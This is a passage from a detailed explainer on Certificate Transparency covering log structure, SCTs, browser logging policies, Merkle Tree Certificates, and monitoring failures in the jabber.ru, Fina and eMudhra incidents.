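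The proofs also do little to show that something is absent. Entries are stored in order of arrival, so the bank cannot get a short proof that the log contains no other certificate for its name. Someone has to read every new entry to check. Crosby and Wallach suggested having each hash in the tree also cover a summary of the entries below it, such as the keywords they contain. A reader could then skip whole branches and still be sure that a list of search results was complete. Certificate logs do not include such summaries in their hashes.

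### How a log differs from a database and a blockchain

In an ordinary database, an administrator can change a record without leaving a trace. The database may keep a history of changes, but the same administrator can usually edit that too. If outsiders had held tree heads for a log of DigiNotar's certificates, they could have detected any deletion from that log, but they could have recovered the deleted entries only if someone had also copied them.

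A blockchain uses hashes in a similar way, and according to Decentralized Thoughts, the paper that introduced Bitcoin cites both time-stamping papers. The main difference is that a transparency log has one operator, who alone decides which entries to accept and in what order, while in a blockchain many computers whose owners need not trust one another follow a protocol to agree on each new block. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda describes transparency logs as a way to add cryptographic accountability to centralised systems.

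Having a single operator makes a log simpler and cheaper to run, since entries don't have to wait for several parties to agree. However, the operator can refuse an entry, go offline or present a split view, in which different users see conflicting versions of the log. A blockchain's agreement protocol is meant to prevent such conflicts, whereas a log relies on people finding them afterwards. This arrangement is reasonable for certificates, because browsers can stop accepting a bad log and CAs can use another. A payment system needs agreement in advance more, because two conflicting payments cannot both be valid.

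### Publishing the tree as files

Under the 2013 design, a reader requests a particular proof from the log's server, which finds the necessary hashes and sends them. The proof depends on the entry and on the size of the log at that moment, so few requests are identical and the server has to compute most proofs from scratch.

Newer logs publish the tree itself as a set of small files called tiles, and readers assemble the proofs from them. *tiles* (2026), the pkg.go.dev documentation for a piece of Let's Encrypt's software, describes the format. A tile holds up to 256 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 8 kilobytes when full. It represents eight layers of the tree but stores only the lowest, because readers can compute the others from it. The seven-entry log would fit in a single unfinished tile containing *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f* and *j*. In a large log, a second level of tiles holds the hashes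 of full groups of 256 entries, a third holds the hashes of groups of 65,536, and so on.

transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs*, by the Google team behind the widely used log software Trillian, stresses that the hashing and the proofs remain the same. Trillian already stored its trees in tiles internally, and the new design simply lets readers download them. A full tile never changes, because it covers only full groups of entries. Content delivery networks, which keep copies of files on servers around the world, can therefore answer most requests without contacting the log.

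Readers have to download more data. In a log of 2³¹ entries, the 31 hashes of an inclusion proof are spread over four tiles totaling about 29 kilobytes, nearly 30 times the size of the proof alone. But the tiles are the same for every reader, and a reader who checks many entries can reuse them.

Operators seem to save a lot of money, though how much is disputed. In a year-long trial, Let's Encrypt recorded all its certificates, which made up most of those on the public web, in three logs running Sunlight, Valsorda's tile-based software. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) reports that one server per log comfortably handled the incoming certificates. Valsorda put the cost of running his own log at about $10,000 a year, while Let's Encrypt had said that its older logs cost nearly seven figures a year.

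MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency*, a statement by a certificate search service, disputes that comparison. MerkleMap calculates that 20 terabytes of database storage would cost $27,600 a year at Amazon's list price. It puts the whole database system at no more than $100,000 to $200,000 on Amazon's cloud, or under $20,000 on dedicated machines. MerkleMap has a stake in the dispute because services that read the logs must rewrite their software for the new format. Its figures still suggest that much of the saving could come from leaving expensive cloud databases rather than from tiles. They don't account for the other advantage of tiles, that extra readers add little work for the operator.

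Let's Encrypt now runs only tile-based logs. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that the older logs would stop accepting certificates in November 2025 and shut down in February 2026.

Separating reads from writes limited the effect of an overload in August 2026. Someone began copying large numbers of certificates into one of Valsorda's logs, which raised submissions from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400. Valsorda (2026) reports in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* that the log rejected most submissions for about half an hour, but readers were unaffected because the tiles do not depend on the overloaded database. The log also included every certificate it had accepted, as promised to the CAs. An older log may return an SCT, a signed promise to include a certificate, before adding the certificate to the tree, and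 can then miss the deadline for adding it. Sunlight avoids this by signing the SCT only after publishing a tree head that covers the entry.

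## How certificates enter the logs and how browsers require it

A browser that rejects unlogged certificates has a fraction of a second to check whether a certificate is in a log. Certificate Transparency has the website supply the evidence, because asking the log at every visit would slow down the page and show the log's operator which sites people read. Each log that accepts a certificate returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), in which the log's operator promises to add the certificate within a stated time. The browser receives the SCTs together with the certificate.

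### From the request to the browser

Suppose bank.example orders a certificate, and the CA has checked that the bank controls the name. The CA wants to put the SCTs inside the certificate so that the bank doesn't have to change anything on its server. But a log can sign an SCT only for a certificate it has received, and inserting the SCT afterwards would change the certificate. The CA gets around this by first logging a near-copy, called a precertificate. The 2013 specification by Laurie, Langley and Kasper sets out the procedure.

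1. The CA fills in the bank's name, public key, dates and serial number, adds a marker known as the poison extension, and signs the result. Browsers must reject any certificate with a critical extension they don't understand, and the poison extension is critical, so nobody can use the precertificate on a website.
2. The CA sends the precertificate and its chain to several logs. Each log checks that the chain leads to a root on its list.
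3. Each log returns an SCT. It contains the log's identity, the time, and a signature over the time, the content of the certificate without the poison, and a hash of the issuing CA's key.
4. The CA removes the poison, inserts the SCTs, and signs the final certificate, which keeps the same serial number.
5. When a customer visits the bank, her browser takes the SCTs back out of the certificate. This restores the content that the logs signed, and the browser checks each signature with the log's public key, which it has from a list supplied by its vendor.

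The specification treats a CA's signature on a precertificate as a binding statement that the CA intends to issue the certificate. Signing a precertificate for the wrong person therefore counts as mis-issuance, which means signing a certificate that the name's owner did not authorise or that breaks the rules. Otherwise, a CA with a bad precertificate in the logs could claim that it never issued the certificate, and outsiders, who often find only the precertificate, could not disprove it.

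A server can also deliver SCTs outside the certificate, in the TLS handshake or in an OCSP response. This requires no precertificate, but the server must be configured to do it. Hardenize, a service that tests websites' security settings, describes this method as rare.

### A promise with a deadline

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log, but the operator can produce one only after signing a tree head that covers the new entry. The designers did not want CAs to wait for that, so they let the operator answer at once and add the entry later, within a period called the maximum merge delay. Apple accepts only logs with a maximum merge delay of 24 hours or less.

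The interceptor in the café can exploit this delay. If he tricks a CA into issuing a certificate for bank.example, he gets valid SCTs with it and can use it immediately, but an older log may not show the entry until the next day. He may steal the customer's password before the bank can find the certificate in the log. Newer logs such as Sunlight avoid this delay by publishing the entry before they sign the SCT, but browsers accept SCTs from both kinds of log.

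A dishonest operator could also sign an SCT and never add the entry. As Hardenize points out, a CA and two log operators could produce a certificate that passes the browser's check but appears in no public log. If the CA ran one of the logs, it would need only one other log operator. A government could compel them to do this if they were all in one country. Most logs also ran the same software, so one serious flaw could have exposed several at once. An operator who omits an entry risks being caught, because anyone who has the SCT can ask for an inclusion proof once the deadline has passed, and the SCT is evidence that the operator must provide one.

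### What the browsers require

Chrome's Certificate Transparency policy requires SCTs from two different logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer one. In both cases, the SCTs must come from at least two log operators. Apple and Mozilla use the same numbers. The three-log requirement is going out of use as the maximum certificate lifetime falls.

Logs close from time to time, and Chrome's rules allow for this. At least one of the SCTs embedded in a certificate must come from a log that Chrome still recognises when it checks the certificate. The others may come from retired logs, as long as the operator signed them before the log retired. A bank's certificate therefore keeps working if one of its two logs closes but fails if both do.

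To get a log onto Chrome's list, its operator must apply under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* and keep meeting the policy's requirements. Chrome then assigns each log a state. "Qualified" means that Google has accepted the log, and "usable" means that enough copies of Chrome recognise it for CAs to rely on it. A "read-only" log takes no new entries, and Chrome counts SCTs from a "retired" log only if they predate its retirement. Apple runs its own programme, which requires a log to be reachable 99% of the time by Apple's measurements, accept certificates from every CA in Apple's root store, add each certificate within the merge delay, and never show conflicting versions of its tree. Firefox builds its list from Chrome's, so Google's decisions about logs also affect Firefox users.

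Most log retirements are routine. Operators divide their logs by certificate expiry date. Tuscolo2026h2, the log that was overloaded in August, takes certificates that expire in the second half of 2026. Once those certificates have all expired, browsers no longer need the log.

Checking SCTs works only if the browser's list of logs is recent. An old copy of Chrome's list might include none of the logs that CAs now use, and Chrome would then reject nearly every site. Tong (2026) notes in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy* that Chrome and Firefox avoid this by no longer requiring SCTs once their list is more than 70 days old. Someone who hasn't updated their browser in that time therefore loses the protection without warning. Tong found no such limit in Apple's policy.

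Site owners lose some privacy through compulsory logging, because every name in a certificate becomes public when the CA logs it, including the names of internal servers and unannounced products. Developers proposed ways of hiding part of the name, but Chromium's guide to Certificate Transparency rules them out for Chrome because an attacker or an untrustworthy CA could hide certificates in the same way. The bank can instead order a certificate for *.bank.example, which covers all the names directly under its domain without listing them. It can also run a private CA for its own staff, since browsers don't require SCTs when a user or employer has installed that CA's root by hand.

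### How logging became compulsory

Google introduced the requirement in steps. It began in 2015 with "extended validation" certificates, an expensive kind for which the CA checks the company's legal identity. Chrome displayed the company's name in green only if the CA had logged the certificate. Google planned to require logging for all new certificates from October 2017, but gave CAs another six months. The rule covers certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Chrome began to show a full-page warning for unlogged ones that July. Apple requires logging for certificates issued after 15 October 2018. Firefox did not enforce logging on desktop computers until version 135, in February 2025.

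The rules on how many SCTs a certificate needs, and on who runs the logs that issue them, also changed. Apple changed first, planning to enforce a stricter policy from iOS 14.6 and macOS 11.4 in 2021, so a one-year certificate with two SCTs could work in Chrome and fail on an iPhone. Chrome required one SCT to come from a log run by Google. This made collusion harder, but no CA could issue a certificate that worked in Chrome without Google's logs. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced that Google would drop this condition for certificates issued from 15 April 2022 and instead require SCTs from logs run by two different operators.

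CAs had commercial reasons to comply. A shop whose new certificate produced a full-page warning in Chrome would lose customers within hours and would probably buy its next certificate elsewhere. Browser vendors could apply this pressure without inspecting the CA or proving wrongdoing. Some CAs had logged voluntarily (Let's Encrypt has done so since it opened in 2015), but voluntary logging was not enough, because an intruder at any one CA could avoid the logs as long as browsers accepted unlogged certificates. The browsers' rules still allow a CA to issue a certificate without SCTs, but browsers that enforce logging will refuse it unless the server supplies SCTs in another way.

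This also explains why Firefox users had some protection before 2025. A CA doesn't know which browser a bank's customers will use, so it logs the certificate for all of them. Certificates that a CA issued by mistake therefore appeared in the logs too. But an attacker who controlled a CA could have used an unlogged certificate against Firefox users for almost seven years after Chrome's deadline.

### Software that does not check

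Most software other than browsers still does not require SCTs, including the download tools curl and wget and the standard TLS libraries for Python, Java and Go. OpenSSL, a library used in much server software, has been able to check SCTs since 2016, but programmers have to turn the checks on. Cameras, payment terminals and other devices typically use libraries like these. To require SCTs, their makers would also have to send every device an updated list of logs every few weeks, and many devices rarely get updates.

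Apple built the check into its operating systems, not just its browser, so an unlogged certificate can also break connections in apps that use the system's networking functions.

An intruder who broke into a CA, as one did at DigiNotar, could therefore still do damage without logging a certificate. The intruder could sign one for a site that distributes software and use it against a company whose servers fetch updates with curl. The servers would check the chain, the dates and the name, and accept the file. The rules for the next kind of certificate won't prevent this by themselves, because Benjamin and colleagues allow programs with no logging requirement to check only the CA's signature, which they say fits many existing applications.

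### Why larger signatures call for a new design

Engineers at Google, Apple and Cloudflare are developing the planned successor, Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs), with Valsorda. (Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of websites.) They are working on it at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards.

The main problem with signature schemes designed to withstand quantum computers is size. The most compact schemes in use today have 32-byte keys and 64-byte signatures. ML-DSA-44, one of the replacements, has 1,312-byte keys and 2,420-byte signatures. An ordinary certificate with two SCTs carries three signatures, one from the CA and two from the logs. With ML-DSA-44, these would grow from 192 bytes to 7,260, and the server sends them at the start of every new connection.

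The logs would also grow, because each entry contains a public key and the CA's signature. Shorter certificate lifetimes would add to this by requiring more entries. Benjamin and colleagues take the 2.1 billion certificates that were unexpired in June 2025 and assume that each lasts seven days and is renewed after 126 hours. CAs would then issue about 17 million certificates an hour, compared with 444,000 at the time. With ML-DSA-44, the keys and signatures alone would add about 63 gigabytes an hour to a log that accepted every certificate.

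### Issuing a certificate by logging it

A CA currently signs a certificate and then sends it to logs run by others. With Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs), the CA keeps its own log and issues a certificate by adding an entry to it.

The bank's server requests a certificate, and the CA checks that the bank controls the name, as it does now. The CA then adds an unsigned entry to the log with the name, the dates and a hash of the bank's public key. Every few seconds the CA signs the new state of the log. It also signs the part of the tree that covers the latest entries, and so accepts responsibility for every certificate in that part. Google's *Chrome Security* blog noted in February 2026 that one such signature could cover millions of certificates.

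The CA next sends the log to cosigners, services that check the log and add their own signatures. One kind, called a witness, checks only that the log has grown without changes to earlier entries. Another kind, called a mirror, also keeps a public copy of the entries. The CA then assembles the certificate from the bank's details, an inclusion proof, and the signatures of the CA and the cosigners.

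The proof can be short because it leads only to the part of the tree that the CA has just signed. Suppose the CA had signed the previous section's seven-entry log when it had four entries, and now signs it at seven. The new entries, E4 to E6, all lie under the hash *l*. To show that E5 is among them, the certificate needs only *e* and *j*, which the browser uses to compute *i* and then *l*. A proof for the whole tree would also need *k*.

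This removes the need for a precertificate. The CA can add the proof and the signatures without changing the log entry, because they go into the field that normally holds the CA's signature, which the entry does not cover. There is also no merge delay, because the entry has to be in the log before anyone can compute the proof. And because only the CA can add entries, outsiders can't flood the log with copied certificates, as someone did to Valsorda's log in August.

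An intruder with full control of the CA's signing servers could still make the CA sign a false entry, but browsers would not accept the certificate without a cosigner's signature. An honest cosigner signs only what is consistent with the log it has already seen. If the cosigner is a mirror, the false entry is in a public copy before browsers accept the certificate. Chrome will require two signatures on its slow certificates, one from the CA and one from a mirror that Chrome recognises, according to *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*. A CA that wanted to hide a certificate would then need one dishonest mirror, whereas under today's rules it needs two dishonest log operators, unless it runs one of the logs itself. Apple's stricter plan calls for three cosignatures, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026).

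Recovering from a CA break-in should be easier, because a certificate's serial number gives its position in the CA's log and browsers can hold a list of revoked ranges. If the date of the break-in is known, a browser vendor could reject every entry added after it and keep the earlier ones. The copying trick that made DigiNotar's older certificates suspect would not work, because the log entry at an older certificate's position already commits the CA to the original key.

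### Slow and fast certificates

MTCs come in two forms, which Ristić (2026) calls slow and fast in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*. The slow form, which the draft calls a standalone certificate, is the one just described. The bank can have it within seconds, but its signatures make it large. The fast form, or landmark-relative certificate, contains an inclusion proof but no signatures, and usually takes a couple of hours to become available.

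The fast form works because the browser receives the hashes it needs in advance. The CA regularly marks the current size of its log as a "landmark", perhaps once an hour. The browser vendor checks the signatures on the entries added since the previous landmark and sends the hashes covering those entries to its browsers in the background. When the customer visits the bank, her browser can signal which landmarks it has. If one of them covers the bank's certificate, the server sends the fast form, and the browser computes a hash from the proof and compares it with its stored hash. Otherwise the server sends the slow form. With hourly landmarks and seven-day certificates, a browser needs to store at most 338 hashes per CA, or about 11 kilobytes.

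The table compares what the server has to send to authenticate its public key. The sizes come from the July 2026 draft by Benjamin and colleagues or are sums of its figures. They assume that one CA the size of Let's Encrypt issues 4.4 million certificates an hour and signs its log every two seconds.

| Form of certificate | Signatures, CA keys and proofs, in bytes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary certificate with two SCTs, today's smallest signatures | 192 |
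| The same with ML-DSA-44 | 7,260 |
| The same with ML-DSA-44, if the server also sends an intermediate | 10,992 |
| Slow MTC with two ML-DSA-44 signatures | 5,224 |
| Slow MTC with three ML-DSA-44 signatures | 7,644 |
| Fast MTC | 736 |

The slow form alone does little to reduce certificate size. If the CA's own signature counts as one of the three signatures Apple requires, a slow certificate for Apple's devices would be slightly larger than an ordinary ML-DSA-44 certificate from an intermediate the browser already knows. Most of the gain for visitors depends on how often their browsers are up to date enough to use the fast form.

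The table also leaves out the server's public key and its signature on the handshake, which the server must always send. With ML-DSA-44, these add 3,732 bytes. A connection with a fast certificate would therefore carry about 4.5 kilobytes in total, compared with 11 to 15 kilobytes for the old design.

Log entries are smaller in both forms because they contain no signature and only a 32-byte hash of the key. CAs may also delete entries that expired long ago, keeping only the hashes that the remaining proofs need. Browser vendors can set how long entries must stay available, which matters to anyone investigating an old certificate.

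### The seven-day limit

MTCs will also be short-lived. Chrome's draft policy allows up to 47 days, but according to Ristić, a CA's main signing key can only issue certificates of up to seven days, and longer ones need separate cosigners, which are otherwise optional. Apple has announced a flat cap of seven days, so a site that wants the same certificate to work on iPhones will have to accept that limit.

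A short lifetime partly makes up for weak revocation, because a false certificate, or a real one whose private key an attacker has stolen, expires within a week. But websites have less time to recover from a failed renewal. With a 47-day certificate renewed after 30 days, the operator has about two weeks to fix a problem. Ristić calculates that a seven-day certificate renewed after four days leaves three days, or roughly one working day if the failure falls on a weekend. Renewing after 126 hours, as the draft's own estimate assumes, would leave only 42 hours.

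Nobody can manage this by hand, particularly since a site may need up to four certificates at once: two conventional ones for older browsers and the two forms of MTC. Renewal will rely on ACME, the protocol servers already use to request certificates automatically. An outage at a large CA would also become more serious, because many of its customers' certificates would expire within days.

### Timetables

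The expected dates for MTCs have moved earlier during 2026. In February, Google planned to have MTCs in production by roughly the end of 2027. On 3 December, in the notice that also announced the end of P-256 CA keys, Google said it was working with CAs to make MTCs available "very early next year" and that compatibility testing had begun. Most other major browsers have also announced support. In September, Apple committed to MTCs for websites.

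Cloudflare wants to be one of the first CAs to issue MTCs. It has never issued a publicly trusted certificate, but *Cloudflare targets Q1 2027 for its first quantum-safe web certificates* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it has applied to the root programmes of Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. Cloudflare argues, among other things, that the web needs another large source of free certificates in case Let's Encrypt runs into trouble. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), it now aims to be ready to issue MTCs by the end of March 2027 and has moved the deadline for its whole post-quantum migration from 2029 to the end of 2027. *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* (Ferreira, 2026) connects the new deadline with worries that AI will help to break current cryptography.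 About 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network already use post-quantum key agreement, but they still rely on conventional certificates.

Let's Encrypt planned a test service for late 2026 and a production-ready one for 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt works toward post-quantum certificates at web scale*. The standard is unfinished, and its details may still change. The IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)* page lists a new draft from 1 November.

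Ordinary certificates with SCTs will remain in use alongside MTCs, because many older devices will never support the new format. Cloudflare has therefore agreed to buy a root certificate from the CA GlobalSign. Devices, including some that no longer receive updates, have trusted that root since 2012.

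## Who reads the logs, and what they have caught and missed

A browser can check that a certificate carries valid SCTs, but not whether the domain's owner requested it. Monitors therefore search the logs for unauthorised certificates. Anyone can run a monitor because the logs are public.

### What a monitor does

Suppose a monitor watches the logs for the owner of bank.example. It repeats the same cycle for every log that browsers accept.

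1. It fetches the log's latest tree head, checks the operator's signature, and sees how many entries the log has gained since the last visit.
2. It downloads the new entries.
3. It hashes them, adds the hashes to its own copy of the tree, and compares the resulting top hash with the signed one. If they match, the operator has handed over every entry and has not changed any that the monitor read earlier.
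4. It extracts the names from each certificate or precertificate and compares them with a watch list. The bank's list should include bank.example, every name beneath it, wildcards such as *.bank.example, and the numerical IP addresses of the bank's servers, since CAs can issue certificates for those too.
5. It alerts the bank to each match.

The bank then has to determine whether it ordered the certificate, because the monitor can't. If an intruder tricks the bank's usual CA, the false certificate has the same issuer, name and lifetime as a real one. It differs in the serial number and public key, which also change at many ordinary renewals. The bank therefore needs a record of every certificate its staff and suppliers have ordered.

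A shop with one website can remember which certificates it ordered. In a bank, several departments, an advertising agency and a cloud provider may all order certificates, and nearly every alert will be about a legitimate one. Shorter certificate lifetimes add to the alerts, because a site that renews every four days produces about 90 a year for a single name. The bank can reduce them by giving the monitor a list of the public keys that the bank's own servers have generated, so that it is alerted only to certificates with other keys.

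### Who does the reading

Few site owners run their own monitor, because they would have to download everyone's certificates to find a handful of their own. Most owners who monitor the logs use a service instead. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) mentions that the company operates both logs and a monitor that alerts customers to certificates issued for their domains.

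Search sites copy the logs into a database where anyone can look up a domain's certificates. The best known is crt.sh, which the CA Sectigo maintains. Cloudflare added a public dashboard of log data to its Radar site in September 2025. A search site is useful once somebody suspects a problem, but it does not warn a domain owner who never visits.

Browser vendors read the logs to supervise CAs. In 2015, Google found unauthorised Symantec certificates for its own domain names in the logs. Researchers look for patterns that no single domain owner would search for. Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026) started with leaked private keys that the security company GitGuardian had collected. They computed the public key from each private key, hashed it, and looked for the same hash in Google's historical databases of logged certificates. A match showed which website the key belonged to. The researchers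 had to deal with the volume of data, the processing time and the disappearance of old logs.

An outsider can recognise a malformed name or a leaked key, but when a certificate for a bank looks normal, usually only the bank can say whether it ordered it.

### jabber.ru: six months in the logs

In 2023 someone intercepted connections to jabber.ru, the largest Russian service for the chat protocol XMPP, whose servers were in Germany. *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* (ValdikSS, 2023) reports that the interceptor obtained several certificates from Let's Encrypt and used a proxy in front of the servers to decrypt users' connections and pass them on. The traffic was rerouted inside the networks of the two hosting companies, Hetzner and Linode, and the investigators found no sign of a break-in at the servers.

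ValdikSS believes the authorities forced the companies to set up the interception as a lawful wiretap. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* also describes the German state as the likely organiser, but notes that the companies might have agreed to a request voluntarily.

The interceptor could get certificates by intercepting traffic directly in front of the servers. When a CA checks control of a name by connecting to the site, someone in that position can answer in the site's place. Checking from several remote points, as the industry's rules now require, would not have helped, because every connection would still have reached the interceptor first.

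Let's Encrypt logs every certificate it issues, so the certificates used to intercept jabber.ru's traffic were public the whole time, but nobody at jabber.ru noticed them. The interception was discovered only because the interceptor let one of the certificates expire. It may have lasted from 18 April to 19 October, according to the news site The Record, though the investigators could confirm only 90 days. A monitor could have alerted the operators within about a day after the first certificate was issued.

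A participant in *Presumed gov MitM discovered due to expired LE certs*, a thread on Let's Encrypt's forum, called the case a good example of what the logs and the extensions to CAA records are for. The extensions let a site name both the CA that may issue its certificates and the customer account that may order them. Let's Encrypt would then refuse an order from any other account, unless the person ordering could also tamper with the site's DNS records. Such a restriction could have prevented the false certificates, while a monitor would only have reported them.

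### Fina: a monitor that missed its owner's certificates

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which runs it. This surprised Cloudflare, which should have been much harder to surprise. 1.1.1.1 is a public service that looks up the addresses of websites, and it is named after its own numerical address. Anyone who could impersonate it could see which sites people visit and send them to false ones.

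Fina revoked the first certificate after 33 minutes and several others within a few minutes, but one stayed valid for more than three months. Someone raised the matter on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, about 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate. Two people then reported it through Cloudflare's channel for security problems, but staff misjudged both reports. Cloudflare began to act on 3 September, after *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), posted to a public mailing list, described three certificates that were still valid. Fina revoked them the next day.

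Cloudflare gives three reasons for its failure. Its alert system didn't handle certificates for IP addresses. The company managed so many names that staff could not review every alert, and it had not built good enough filters. Because the alerts were noisy, it had also left them off for some of its domains.

Fina said it had been testing its systems and had entered the wrong addresses. It told Cloudflare that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this, but found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates. The possible damage was limited because Fina was in Microsoft's root store but not in those of Chrome, Apple or Mozilla.

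Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Most programs that make encrypted DNS queries don't require SCTs, so they could have accepted a certificate that Fina had never logged.

After Zhang posted his report, other readers quickly found more problems. One noticed a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle. Another, posting as Wayne, listed certificates for internal network addresses and for names containing spaces, which cannot be valid. These certificates were already in the public logs. People who don't own the address or name can spot such faults, but someone still has to check the certificates of a small CA that most browsers ignore.

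### eMudhra: keys that anyone could guess

On 17 October 2026 a researcher also called Wayne reported that the private keys of eight intermediates at the Indian CA eMudhra were compromised. Wayne proved it by signing a short message with each key (Jackson 2026, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*). Anyone could check the signatures with the public keys in the certificates.

Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, shows how little work this took. The keys belong to a widely used type called P-384. The private key is a number *d*, and the public key is

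*d* × *G*,

where *G* is a fixed, published point on a mathematical curve. The multiplication means adding *G* to itself *d* times under the curve's own rules. Computing the public key from *d* is easy. Working back to *d* is impractical as long as *d* is a random number of 384 bits, which leaves about 10¹¹⁵ possibilities.

In eMudhra's private keys, the first 47 of the 48 bytes were zero. For the intermediate named EM OV TLS CA - G3C, the private key *d* was 4. An attacker could compute 1 × *G*, 2 × *G* and so on, compare each result with the public key in the certificate, and find a match on the fourth attempt. The remaining byte can't exceed 255, so no key could take more than 255 attempts. Helme recovered all eight private keys on a laptop in under a second.

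CAs create such keys in a "key ceremony", a formal procedure that follows a prepared script. According to Zeltser, eMudhra traced the weak keys to a faulty script in its ceremony of April 2025. Anyone could therefore have used the keys for about a year and a half. A watch list of names could not have revealed the weakness, and ordinary certificate checks would also have missed it, because 4 × *G* is a valid public key. To find it, someone had to try small numbers as private keys.

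#### What the logs could establish

An attacker with one of the six keys meant for website certificates could have signed a certificate for bank.example without access to eMudhra's computers. Chrome would have rejected it without SCTs, which the attacker could get only by submitting the certificate to public logs. The logs would have accepted it because its chain led to a trusted root. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) announced the block on the intermediates, and Helme relays Chrome's finding that no website certificate from them had ever appeared in the logs. So nobody could have used a forged certificate successfully in Chrome under its default settings, provided the log operators had kept their promise to publish every certificate they issued SCTs for.

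The search was unusually easy to interpret because eMudhra said it had never issued a website's certificate from these intermediates, so any entry would have been suspicious. After the DigiNotar break-in, nobody could give users a comparable assurance.

Even with the logs, an attacker willing to leave a record could have logged a forged certificate and used it against Chrome users until somebody noticed and the browser vendors reacted. The vendors moved quickly once they knew. Jackson, in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, reports that Mozilla received the warning at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the intermediates in Firefox by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same evening, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

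#### Software that ignored the logs

An attacker could have used an unlogged certificate against curl and most other software that does not require SCTs. Helme points out that such programs usually don't check revocation either and read their list of trusted roots from a file. Finding nothing in the logs therefore doesn't show whether these programs were attacked. It also doesn't show whether the other two intermediates were misused, because they were for signing software and the browsers' logging rules cover only website certificates.

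eMudhra revoked the intermediates, but a program that doesn't check revocation needed a new list of roots or some other update. Sectigo had also signed all eight keys in May 2025, which gave each of them a second path to a trusted root. Removing only eMudhra's root would have left that path open. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* listed updates for Go and for Python's certificate package, while those for Node.js and the PHP tool Composer were still pending. On Apple's computers, the operating system blocked the intermediates, but the built-in copy of curl read a separate file that Apple had not updated.

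Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026), published on 30 October, looked for attempts to exploit the keys. According to a summary by the news site AiSeek, *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026), the 22,000 attempts were logged in one week. This figure counts connection attempts, not attackers or victims. Some may have been harmless. Jackson's site, for example, invited people to test their software against certificates from the weak intermediates.

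#### The company's exit

On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global market for website certificates. IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026) reports that the business brought in about 1% of eMudhra's revenue, which the company said no longer justified the compliance work and unwelcome attention. The chairman said eMudhra had handled the incident diligently and revoked the intermediates within 14 hours of discovery. eMudhra offered its customers certificates from Sectigo instead.

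Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) said that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the eight known keys. It said Chrome would reject certificates under the company's remaining root if their earliest SCT was dated after 16 November, though the date and the approach might change.

### How complete are the monitors?

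Domain owners who do watch the logs still depend on a monitor to find every certificate. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) made the first systematic study of this in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*. They analysed 88 public logs and asked five monitoring services for the certificates of 6,000 popular websites, about three million certificates in all. None of the services could guarantee a complete list for a domain. For some domains, even the five lists combined were probably incomplete.

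The study also found that it was impractical for ordinary site owners to run their own monitors. Even the smallest set of logs a monitor had to follow produced an average of five million records, about 28 gigabytes, a day. The load has since grown, and by mid-2025 CAs were issuing more than ten million certificates a day, most of which went into at least two logs.

In *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed a "watcher", a program that checks monitoring services by sending several of them the same query and investigating any differences between their answers. In a 52-day trial and follow-up experiments, they compared six services on about 6,000 domains and 8.26 million certificates, and found 14 potential flaws in how the services were designed or built.

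A watcher catches an omission only if at least one service returns the missing certificate. Both studies show that a service can fail to return a certificate that is in the logs, and an attacker who knew of such a gap could try to get a certificate that the service would miss. The studies measured ordinary certificates, so they don't show how many false ones have gone unnoticed.

The customer of a monitoring service can't easily tell whether it has missed a certificate, because a log provides no short proof that a list of certificates for a name is complete. Using two independent services reduces the risk. A customer can also order a certificate for an unused name and see whether the alert arrives. Cloudflare would have discovered that its system ignored IP addresses if it had tried this with one of its own.

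### What the logs give away

Attackers read the logs too, because a new certificate often reveals a new server. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*. They obtained certificates for decoy names that outsiders could learn about only from the logs, and scanners tried to reach those names within minutes.

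Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis (2022) repeated the idea on a larger scale in *Uninvited Guests*. Over ten weeks they created 4,657 certificates for new names, which attracted 1.5 million web requests from 31,898 IP addresses. Fewer than 2% of those addresses were also used by bots that scan the internet by trying one address after another, so the logs had attracted a largely separate group of visitors. The researchers identified 105 malicious campaigns among them, though not all the visitors were hostile.

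A company that gets its certificate before setting the administrator's password is therefore taking a real risk, which it can avoid by finishing the setup first. A wildcard certificate keeps the individual names out of the logs, but anyone who steals its private key from one server can impersonate every name it covers.

Some companies avoided the logs. *Chrome Policy Update 2026*, a notice from the certificate seller Certera, describes a setting that let customers of DigiCert, a large CA, keep certificates for internal addresses and unannounced products out of the logs. DigiCert planned to remove the setting by 15 June 2026.

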